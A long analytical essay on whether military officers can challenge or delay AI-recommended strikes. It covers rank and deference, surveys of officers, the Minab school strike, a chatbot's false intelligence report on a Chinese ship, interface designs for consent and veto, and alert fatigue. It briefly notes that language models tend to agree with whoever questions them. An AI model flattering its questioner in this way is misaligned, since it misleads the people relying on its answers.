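In a headquarters that uses an AI decision support system, an analyst, perhaps a sergeant or a lieutenant, is often best placed to spot a bad recommendation because they can open the source image. The commander who can stop the strike sees a line on a list with a label and a score. The analyst's concerns must pass through several people to reach the commander, and each may shorten them. A written note may also go unread, as an analyst's note about the Minab school reportedly did.

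United 173 suggests that an analyst who raises a doubt should say what it means for the decision. In the case of the suspected rocket store, "the imagery is a bit dated" leaves the commander to work that out, just as reporting the fuel in pounds left the captain to work out how much flying time remained. The commander can act more easily on "the newest picture is fourteen months old, a drone can be there in fifteen minutes, and I recommend waiting".

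Speaking up is harder if a general has already endorsed the recommendation, because the analyst then has to dispute both a superior and software that has presumably passed its tests. But the general's endorsement may not be independent evidence that the recommendation is right. Suppose the system is right nine times in ten. If the general endorses 95% of its recommendations whether they are right or wrong, the chance that an endorsed one is right is still 90%. If he endorses 95% of the right ones but only half of the wrong ones, the chance rises to about 94%. The analyst therefore needs to know what the general looked at before agreeing.

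An analyst often has good reason to defer to a general, who may have read secret reports that the analyst is not cleared to see. The captain of United 173, by contrast, had the same fuel gauges in front of him as his crew. An analyst who cannot tell whether the general has better information or has just accepted the machine's answer will usually assume he has better information. The general can prevent this by saying what he has checked, or by withholding his opinion until the analysts have given theirs.

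### What officers of different ranks think of AI

Senior officers might make up for some of their juniors' silence if they distrusted AI more than the juniors did. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, has surveyed both groups. In October 2023 he questioned officers at the Army and Navy war colleges, from which the services draw their future generals and admirals.

In an experiment reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), officers read about an AI used for either battlefield or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8% lower than that of a group that read a neutral description when the AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and 10.5% lower when humans oversaw those decisions. More educated officers trusted the technology less. Officers also supported AI for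 battlefield decisions under machine oversight more than they trusted it.

That gap between support and trust matters for the veto because a colonel may approve a machine's recommendation without believing it. In the War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko said that senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because the top leadership describes AI as essential to staying ahead of an enemy. Colonels may feel this pressure from their own superiors. But the survey asked about adopting types of technology, and an officer can sensibly want a system developed before trusting it.

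In a second experiment, nearly 100 of these senior officers each rated nine imaginary systems (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust varied by rank only "to a limited degree", which Lushenko attributes to a strong shared professional culture. The sample may also have been too small and too uniform to show larger differences between ranks, since most of the officers were mid-career or senior and between 36 and 55 years old.

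In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that he found the larger difference when he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

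Cadets and colonels differ in age, education and combat experience as well as rank, and neither sample was representative, so rank may not be the cause. The cadets' answers are also slightly at odds with the West Point experiment, where Kahn and colleagues found that cadets rarely followed wrong advice. The two results are compatible if young officers like the idea of AI but still check its answers when they can see the evidence.

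If the pattern holds in working headquarters, it is unhelpful, because the juniors who can see the raw data would trust the machine more than the seniors, who would see only summaries. None of these surveys included a question about whether an officer would contradict a superior who had endorsed the machine's advice, which a study of the authority gradient would need to measure.

Commanders also should not assume that younger staff understand AI better because they grew up with computers. The philosopher Robert Sparrow warned in the same podcast that people can become less critical of a technology as they get used to it.

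### Where the cockpit comparison fails

An analyst should find it easier to contradict software than to contradict a captain, because software can't take offense or write the analyst's evaluation. The West Point cadets treated advice from an algorithm and from a human analyst much alike, which suggests that the machine has little authority of its own. In a headquarters, its authority probably comes from the people who bought it, praised it or approved its output. Training officers only to question the software would not prepare them to challenge those people.

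A captain can also explain his reasoning. If the KLM captain had said why he thought the runway was clear, the engineer could have replied with what he had just heard on the radio. Many targeting models, by contrast, can only return the same score when someone objects. A system with a chatbot can reply, but language models tend to agree with the person questioning them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the objection was right. Challenges under the two-challenge rule therefore have to go to a person who can open the source data.

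A flawed model can give the same wrong answer to every headquarters that uses it, whereas a captain's mistake endangers one aircraft. An officer who asks a neighbouring unit for a second opinion may get the same model's output and mistake it for independent confirmation. A single well-founded objection could correct the error everywhere, but only if the officer has a way to report it without fear of punishment.

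A flight crew also shares the danger when a mistake goes unchallenged. The flight engineer on United 173 died in the crash, whereas an analyst who keeps quiet about a bad target will probably be unharmed. A crew that is unsure about a runway can nearly always wait, but waiting in combat may let an attack go ahead.

### Adapting the training

Proposals to train officers to challenge AI are still fairly general. Adam Henschke, a philosopher who took part in the podcast, would build on military training in the law of war, which already covers when to question a human command. Lushenko wants military colleges to teach the limits of AI along with its merits. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armed forces should focus less on a model's reliability and more on how well it fits the team of people and machines using it. Assessing fit would at least take rank into account, since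 a reliable model can still fail in a team where nobody dares to report its errors.

A targeting cell could adapt the two-challenge rule fairly directly. An analyst who doubted a recommendation to strike would state the evidence and ask for a specific check. If the commander twice failed to give an adequate reason for going ahead, the analyst could impose a short hold while an officer outside that chain of command looked at the source data. The hold would expire after a set time, so that a junior analyst could not block an operation indefinitely. The hold would not suit cases where the target is about to fire.

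When the machine recommends holding fire and the commander wants to shoot, one challenge should be enough to trigger the hold, unless an attack is imminent. The analyst could then cite the machine's warning, and the commander would have to explain why it was wrong.

A planted error could test a whole team as well as a single officer, provided that only the most junior analyst can see the error and a senior officer has already praised the recommendation. Instructors should assess both of them. If they grade only whether the analyst speaks up, the senior officer can keep dismissing juniors' doubts, as the captain did at Tenerife.

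## Whether there is time to refuse or delay

A short hold while somebody checks the source data helps only if the operation can wait. That depends partly on tempo, the rate at which a force makes and carries out decisions. Commanders want a high tempo because an enemy who is still reacting to the last attack will struggle to launch their own. An officer who asks for fifteen minutes lowers the tempo, and the harm to the operation can range from almost none to severe.

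### What a delay costs

The most obvious risk of delay is that the target leaves, and in the worst case the enemy fires first. Aircraft overhead also burn fuel while the staff deliberate, and if a drone has to return to base, they lose its video. Other recommendations accumulate while they consider the doubtful one.

An officer can weigh these costs against the value of a check. As before, let *p* be the chance that a recommendation to strike is wrong. Let *d* be the chance that the check would reveal the error, and *l* the chance of losing the target in the meantime. If a wrongful strike does harm *H* and a missed one does harm *M*, waiting is better than striking at once when

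*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *l* × *M*

The left side is the harm the check prevents, and the right side is the harm from real targets that escape. Suppose again that a wrongful strike does nine times the harm of a missed target, and that a check catches four errors in five. An officer who sees a 10% chance of error should wait unless the chance of losing the target is above 80%. With a 2% chance of error, the limit falls to about 15%. If the object on the screen may be a missile flying towards a ship, failing to shoot it down could kill as many people as a wrongful shot, and the limit at the same 2% chance of error falls below 2%.

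A US Navy accident in the Red Sea in December 2024 shows how little time officers can have to refuse or delay an attack. The cruiser Gettysburg mistook American jets for anti-ship missiles of the kind that Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing for months. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*, the ship fired at two of them within about a minute. The first missile hit its target, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that the supposed missile carried the blue marking of a friendly aircraft, and somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. But Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports from the Navy's investigation that almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave the order to hold fire, which was too late to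 prevent either shot.

A building stays in place, so *l* is close to zero and even a small chance of error justifies a check. Planners call a target selected in advance a deliberate target. Albergotti reports that the base beside the Minab school would have been one, on a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Any rush to strike such a target is largely the command's choice.

Even then, commanders have some reasons to hurry. An opening attack works best if it hits everywhere at once, before the enemy can disperse its missiles or hide its leaders, and strikes on the first day of the Iran campaign killed the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. But this applies much more to leaders and launchers than to an old naval compound, which planners could have moved to the second day. The war also lasted longer than the target list. Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the White House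 by July that US forces had mostly run out of designated targets (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

### The pace of the Iran campaign

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) puts that at ten times the number they could process before Maven. It also cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven's work on strikes against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The table converts these figures, and the total for the campaign's first 38 days, into time per target. It assumes work went on around the clock at an even pace, and the number of approvers, twenty, is only illustrative.

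| Reported pace | One approver | Twenty approvers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 targets a day, before Maven | 14 minutes | 4.8 hours each |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes each |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes each |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes each |

Twenty-nine minutes is enough to open an image and look at its date, but it leaves little slack, so one long review delays the cases after it. Suppose an approver receives a target every 29 minutes and normally needs 20 minutes to review it. If one doubtful case takes an extra hour, the approver will need nearly three and a half hours to catch up. If a normal review takes 27 minutes, catching up takes about 14 and a half hours, and 29 later cases start late. An officer whose reviews normally take 27 minutes will be much more reluctant to ask for extra time, even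 though the doubtful case is the same. The command could avoid the backlog by passing doubtful cases to a spare team.

These averages do not show when the reviews took place. If twenty people had worked on the same 1,000 targets for eight hours a day over the previous sixty days, each target would have received more than nine hours of attention. The final approval on the day could then reasonably have taken seconds.

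The public record does not show which of these is closer to the truth. Albergotti's military sources said that reviewers normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before the strike and send anything odd for a closer comparison of satellite images. They did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison for Minab. Central Command did review targets before operations against Iran, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. But US doctrine makes formal vetting of the underlying intelligence optional, and it is unclear whether anyone started it. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

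There is no official figure for the number of reviewers or the time they spent. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the window for review was "exceedingly small", but did not say how long it was. Oliverio reports that critics at a congressional hearing on September 16 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. The arithmetic makes that plausible for the first day, but confirming it would require the number of staff and the dates of their reviews.

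### The strike on the school in Minab

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 on the morning of February 28. Teachers at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, heard the news and phoned parents to collect their children. The missiles struck at around 10:45, according to a provincial governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes a father who left with his son ten minutes before the strike. Two young relatives had turned down a lift because their own father was on his way.

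Early reports put the death toll above 170. Airwars, a research group in London, later spent months verifying names and identified 157 people, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger. The adults included 26 staff members and five parents who each lost at least one child. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168.

#### The database and the analyst's note

The US target database still listed the school as part of the base next door, although a fence had separated the two by 2016. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it. According to The Decoder, the analyst used a tool that was not linked to the database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry.

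That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. The "no strike" list could have caught the error, but Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and that work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut the office responsible.

The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it was taken after the fence was built. A reviewer with a reason to compare it with a 2013 image, and enough time to do so, could have found the mistake without a new photograph.

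#### The warnings

The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed for "expediency" were alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which retells a CNN report from July. The alerts prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, but Cohen describes a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

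If this is right, the system recommended a check at Minab, and people overrode it in order to strike. The officers who might have acted on that recommendation had superiors who wanted targets quickly. Making it easier for them to reject a machine's advice would not have helped, because the advice was to check. Most arguments about the veto concern the opposite case, in which the system recommends action and an officer wants to stop.

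CNN's account of the warnings relies on anonymous sources, and Central Command did not answer The New Arab's questions. CNN did not say that AI produced the warnings, and a simple rule based on the date of an entry could have done so. It is unclear whether anyone dismissed a warning about this building. Senior commanders may have decided once that the whole list was good enough. An approver further down would then have had to challenge a settled policy as well as an old photograph.

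Rechecking the list would probably not have taken prohibitively long. At half an hour each, the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken twenty analysts about 25 hours. The real task may have been larger, because the database held many more possible targets and some may have needed new imagery. Staff could have started with the oldest entries in built-up areas and held back any they had not yet checked. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) regards the use of the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

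#### The disputed role of AI

Accounts conflict on what part AI played in the strike. Albergotti's sources blamed people, and he argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Klare calls AI's role unclear but writes that the site had been on an AI-generated target list. Defense One sees the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. Central Command declined to say whether AI was involved.

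These accounts are partly about different things. The wrong label came from a database that people had failed to update years before the campaign, so AI almost certainly did not create it. AI could still have moved the entry up the list, or helped produce so many targets at once that nobody had time to question the old ones. The second possibility fits the reported rush, but no public evidence proves it. Planners have rushed before without AI, and a list of deliberate targets can be long because staff added to it over decades.

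#### The inquiry

The Pentagon opened what the US Army calls a 15-6 investigation, which Lawfare describes as a fact-finding inquiry that a commander directs. A general from outside Central Command led it. The command received the report in April. A US official told Cohen that the delay since then came from a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

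In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the November 3 midterm elections. O'Connor wrote on November 26 that the Pentagon had still not released them. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

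The secrecy also affected officers who were still approving strikes. Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved, so only a handful of officers could read them. An officer approving strikes elsewhere in the campaign who saw the same alert about old intelligence could not learn from the inquiry what had happened when others dismissed it.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

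In another case from the same war, somebody stopped to check. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. According to an intelligence report, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) describes how the report was produced. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard intelligence report format, and circulated it. People proposed boarding the ship because the false identification was so alarming, although the chatbot had not recommended it.

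Armed personnel were getting ready and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. The military then called off the operation, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also reports. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

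A late human review of the source stopped the operation. The published accounts leave out who asked for the review, what prompted the doubt and how long the check took, so it may have been a routine step before a risky mission, or one officer may have had to insist on it. These possibilities have very different implications for officers' practical ability to veto a recommendation.

The contrast with Minab still offers some evidence about time. A cargo ship travels slowly, and it takes hours to assemble the aircraft, trained party and plan needed for a boarding. Seizing a Chinese vessel was also a single decision with an obvious risk of war, which gave senior people good reason to reread the report, whereas the school was one entry among a thousand. Officials took a late second look at the report on the ship, while commanders at Minab reportedly bypassed the warnings. This difference is consistent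 with people checking more carefully when they face one grave decision than when they face hundreds. Two cases cannot establish that, however, and reporters are more likely to hear of a near miss that almost starts a war than of an analyst removing a building from a list.

### Whether faster staff work frees time

Defenders of AI in targeting reply that speed gives officers more time to think. Staffs used to spend most of the hours before a decision collecting reports, matching weapons to targets and preparing slides. Admiral Cooper said AI can do hours or days of such work in seconds, and Stanley told Congress that Central Command now synchronises its targeting in hours instead of weeks. A commander who gets a finished plan early has more time left to question it.

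The US Air Force tested part of this claim in 2025, in experiments that compared planning software with human staff. In one experiment, the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. A Space Force general who worked on the project cautioned that some of the software's plans were unworkable because they left out details such as how weather affects a sensor. In a later round, the Air Force judged 97% of the best system's plans workable, compared with 48% of those from people, who typically took about 19 minutes.

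Saving 16 minutes would matter a great deal to an officer whose target may leave in 30, because a human plan leaves 14 minutes for judgment and a machine plan leaves nearly all 30. Some of that gain is lost if the officer has to read ten plans instead of three, or has to find the one that sends an infrared camera into cloud. The experiments measured how fast and how well the software planned, but not whether officers used the extra time to check the target.

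A command can use the saved time to strike more targets instead. At the pace before Maven, the twenty approvers had 4.8 hours, or 288 minutes, for each target. If 240 of those minutes went on work the software now does almost instantly, 48 were left for judgment. With the software, they would have all 288 minutes for judgment at the old pace, but only 29 at the pace of the first day in Iran, fewer than the 48 they had before. Feldstein says that forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

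AI could also speed up the checks. Some targeting experts want software to compare each entry with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any conflict for a person to resolve. Such a check might well have found the school. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore do not get them. He added that AI that merely copies existing tasks can make the error of leaving a false assumption unchallenged happen faster. Faster checks would reduce the delay that caution causes, but a commander in a hurry could bypass their warnings too.

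### Measuring review time

US senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security points out that the bills do not settle how much time an operator needs for human review to be an effective safeguard. One, from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would send uncertain outputs for additional review, which implies a delay of unspecified length.

An armed force could answer much of the question from its own logs. For each target, the logs would need to show when it was nominated, the date of the newest image, and who opened the evidence, when, and for how long. They would also need to show whether a warning appeared, who dismissed it, and what happened to any request to wait. Investigators should separate deliberate targets from fleeting ones, because a median review time of four minutes could be generous for a moving launcher but indefensible for a building that had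 been on the list for ten years. They should also add up the time spent on every review of a target, because a quick final approval may follow weeks of earlier work.

Review times alone would be easy to misread because officers spend longer on difficult cases. Long reviews might go with more mistakes even if the extra time helped. It would be better to compare similar targets that reached the same team when different numbers of cases were waiting. If officers caught fewer errors when the queue was longer, and the system's error rate had not changed, lack of time would be a likely cause. If they caught just as few with an empty queue, more time would probably not help.

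For Minab, a much smaller set of records would be enough. The log should show when each alert about old intelligence appeared, whether it concerned the school's entry or the whole list, and who decided to proceed. Staff schedules would show how many analysts could have checked the entry before the strike. If a few were free, the command had time to check and chose not to use it. If all of them were busy with other targets, investigators would need to ask who set the number of targets for the first day and whether anyone below that person could have reduced it.

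## How screens and procedures make refusal easy or hard

An officer with thirty seconds left can refuse a strike if refusing takes one click, but probably not if it takes a typed explanation and a call to a superior. The software also determines what happens if the officer does nothing. Engineers and commanders choose the steps for refusing and the default outcome long before a target appears. Their choices can make it easier or harder for officers to refuse without changing anyone's formal authority.

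### Consent and exception

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still use. At level 5, which engineers call management by consent, the system carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. At level 6, which they call management by exception, the system acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time.

If an AI recommends striking a parked missile launcher, a consent design holds the recommendation until an officer opens it and clicks to approve, perhaps with a second click to confirm. An exception design shows the recommendation with a countdown, and an officer who agrees doesn't have to do anything. The table shows how the two designs would typically differ, though the details depend on the software.

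| | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| If the officer does nothing | No strike | The strike goes ahead when the countdown ends |
| Clicks to approve | One or two | None |
| Clicks to refuse | None, or one to clear the queue | At least one, before the deadline |
| Record of an approval | Who approved, and when | Only the absence of a veto |
| Record of a refusal | Possibly none, if the officer ignores the proposal | Who vetoed, and when |

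Under management by exception, the system proceeds unless an officer objects, so the log looks the same whether the officer studied the target and agreed, was busy with another one, or had left the room. Management by consent, which requires the officer's approval, leaves a better record of approvals. But if an officer rejects a proposal by ignoring it, it may expire with no record that anyone examined it and found it wrong.

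Requiring an officer's consent sometimes protects civilians less than letting the system act unless an officer objects. Suppose a missile is already in flight when the system detects families arriving at the target. If the system needs consent to divert the missile and the officer is too distracted to respond, the missile will hit the target. A system that diverts the missile unless the officer objects would prevent this.

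What a system does when an officer takes no action matters because people tend to stay with a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found a fairly large average effect (0.68 standard deviations), although it varied a great deal. People stay with defaults partly because they read them as advice, and officers could take a countdown to a strike as a sign of what their command expects.

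Forces accept management by exception mainly where waiting for an operator's approval could be fatal, as in missile defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training in a very complex system.

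### Experiments with drones, missiles and airliners

Few experiments compare the two designs directly, and those that do are small. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Three people worked with each of four screens:

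- The manual screen showed the schedule as a table of text.
- The timeline screen showed it as a coloured chart.
- The advice screen added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule.
- The exception screen armed and fired the weapons automatically, and gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each step.

In the busier session, people with the advice screen scored significantly worse than everyone else. They kept asking to postpone attacks, partly to avoid busy periods that were unlikely to happen, and the requests added to their workload. People with the exception screen did about as well as those with the manual one.

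The researchers also counted strikes on the wrong targets. Commanders sometimes removed a target from the list and announced it in a chat window, where an operator had to notice the message and act on it. The exception group made more of these errors than the timeline and advice groups, and Cummings and Mitchell suspected automation bias. But the manual group also made more of them, even though its weapons fired only on a human command, and the differences between the screens were not statistically significant. Workload explains the errors better than the screens do, since the 12 participants wrongly destroyed seven targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones.

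The advice screen was also an imperfect test of consent, because its recommendations covered when to attack, not whether to. Other comparisons are also inconclusive. In drone experiments by Ruff and colleagues, consent did better in 2002, but a follow-up found no difference. *Effect of pilot and air traffic control experiences* found no significant difference between consent and exception in another drone simulator. Even so, Cummings and Mitchell doubted that exception was suitable for releasing weapons, because the consequences of a single mistake are so severe.

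Management by consent can also fail if people approve things they have not understood. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents. In each descent, either the air traffic controller's instruction contained conflicting goals or the automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected, since they had no reason to look for the extra action. An officer who approves a strike on a launcher could overlook that the software has also switched to a larger munition.

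A screen's layout can hide an error even from someone who looks in the right place. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the relevant page missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In their earlier report on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues also concluded that interfaces contribute to the problem among highly trained users such as pilots.

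A control for refusing also has to be where people will reach for it. At Nagoya in Japan in 1994, a co-pilot accidentally switched an Airbus into the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots pushed against the controls to continue their approach, but the autopilot at that time did not yield to pushing. They could have disconnected it but did not realize they needed to, and 264 people died.

Cummings also tested how a recommendation affects the choice of a missile. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students to choose a Tomahawk missile in flight to redirect to a new target. The students worked from a printed grid of missiles and targets, once with symbols that ranked the best candidates and once without. For half of the students, the computer's top choice was wrong because of a piece of intelligence it could not take into account.

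The symbols made the students significantly faster but had no significant effect on their overall accuracy. Students with the symbols made significantly more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Part of that difference may have come from the extra intelligence, which made the problem harder. The researchers accepted that they had not proved cause and effect, but they removed the recommendation from the next prototype. The software would still rule out missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, and the operator would choose among the rest with no recommendation to follow or refuse.

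### Accepting and rejecting a target in Maven

Public descriptions of Maven explain how a user accepts a recommendation much better than how a user refuses one. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an object the AI detects appears inside a yellow box on satellite or drone imagery. The user selects the object and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can rank these options. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same system.

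At Palantir's conference in March 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief showed how a detection becomes a target. "Left click, right click, left click," he said. The quotation comes from Bivens's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, an essay that is very hostile to the system. Users could also turn individual data feeds on and off, which lets them look for evidence against a detection.

Neither account describes a button for rejecting a target, a box for entering reasons, or what happens to a target that someone sends back. Users can at least reject a detection by correcting the AI's label, and they can presumably also leave it alone. People giving a sales demonstration have little reason to dwell on refusals, so the omission does not mean that Maven lacks these controls.

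Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a product sheet for related software, describes a board on which each target is a card that moves through columns, from identification to strike to damage assessment. An organisation can set the approvals it requires for sensitive targets. The software records changes to each target, including moves between columns, and can warn users about ageing intelligence or nearby sites on the no-strike list. If Maven works the same way, it would record a user moving a card back but might not record a user leaving it untouched. The sheet does not mention Maven, though, and each customer can configure the software differently.

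Customers can also choose how much of the process to automate. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), published by the defence publisher Janes, reports that a human can approve a target and the software can then link the sensor directly to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. In another example from the company, the system sent a target to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. The pilot formally consents, but may see little of the evidence behind the target.

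When staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, each transfer was an accidental safeguard because it gave someone a chance to notice an odd label. The transfers also wasted a lot of time, and copying introduces errors. A force that removes these transfers could add one deliberate check where it would help most, such as on the age of an image.

### Override justification

Supporters of override justification hope that having to give a reason or get a superior's approval will make officers drop weak objections, and that the reasons will help engineers find faults in the system. But officers may drop good objections too.

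Much depends on who reads an officer's reasons for refusing. In a review of psychological experiments, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they must explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know. When they know that person's opinion, they tend to adopt it. An officer who must justify a refusal to a general who wants the strike may therefore give in, while one who writes for a neutral reviewer may examine the evidence more closely.

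#### Judges in Kentucky

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without money bail became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and a judge who departed from it had to give a reason, though a few words were enough.

Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million criminal cases in the state. If judges had followed the recommendations, they would have released about 90% of defendants without a financial condition at the first bail decision, but they released only 29% this way. They must therefore have overridden at least two-thirds of the recommendations to release, so such a weak requirement clearly did not stop them from overriding. Practice changed noticeably when the law took effect, but judges gradually returned to their old habits.

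Judges also did not necessarily override the default in the right cases. Albright (2019) found that they were more likely to depart from it for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk level. In later work on the same state, Albright found that a recommendation to release made judges more lenient in borderline cases, possibly because they would seem less responsible if a defendant went on to commit a crime.

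#### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

The Allegheny screeners face a stricter rule. If a child's risk score is above a certain level, the software calls for an investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's consent to override it. This is closer than the Kentucky case to an officer declining a strike, because the override means leaving a family alone.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that screeners disagreed with the algorithm in about a third of all cases, including those in which they did not need a supervisor's approval to depart from its recommendation. An earlier study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined a period when a technical fault made the software display wrong scores, and worked out what the correct ones would have been. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required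 approval.

This is the best evidence that people can override the right cases even when they have to ask permission. But the screeners had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so a strange score stood out. An approver who sees only a label and a confidence level has much less to go on. The county's supervisors also had no obvious stake in following the score, whereas a commander may badly want the target struck.

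#### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous doses, allergies and drug interactions, and often prompts them to type or select a reason for dismissing the warning. Overriding a drug alert resembles overriding a machine's advice to hold fire, because in both cases the person goes ahead and acts.

Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care, of which clinicians overrode 53%. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. They approved of 92% of the overrides of allergy alerts, many of which were false alarms, but only 12% of the overrides of warnings about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital therefore can't tell from its overall override rate which alerts to remove.

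Two randomised trials by Strom and colleagues (2010) show how much the strength of the obstacle matters. Both concerned drugs that can cause bleeding in patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. In one trial, doctors could not continue until they actively responded to a new alert. They dropped the risky order 25% of the time, compared with 28% for doctors who saw the ordinary alert, so the extra step did not make them more likely to drop it.

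The other trial used an alert that doctors could hardly get past. It raised the share of orders they abandoned from 14% to 57%. It prevented most bad overrides but also delayed some good ones. Four patients had to wait for drugs they needed, and the researchers ended the trial early. A ship's captain would face the same problem, with much less time to get round it, if a system wrongly identified an incoming missile as an airliner and was hard to override.

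### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many of them. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports a similar problem among drone operators. Frequent prompts to consider a new plan raised their workload and worsened overall performance.

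Ignoring frequent warnings may be sensible. Suppose a target list has 1,000 entries and ten of them are wrong. If the software flags 900 entries as old, including all ten wrong ones, a flagged entry has a 1.1% chance of being wrong, compared with 1.0% for the whole list, so the officer learns almost nothing from the warning. If the software instead flags only 50 entries, such as old ones in built-up areas that conflict with newer maps, and these include eight of the ten errors, a flagged entry has a 16% chance of being wrong. The narrower warning misses two errors, but an officer has good reason to stop and check each flagged entry.

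Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. If most of a decades-old database triggered the same alert, staff could have learned to dismiss it, which may help explain why this happened. This is only a guess, because the public accounts do not give the number of alerts.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing software so that people have to think before they accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

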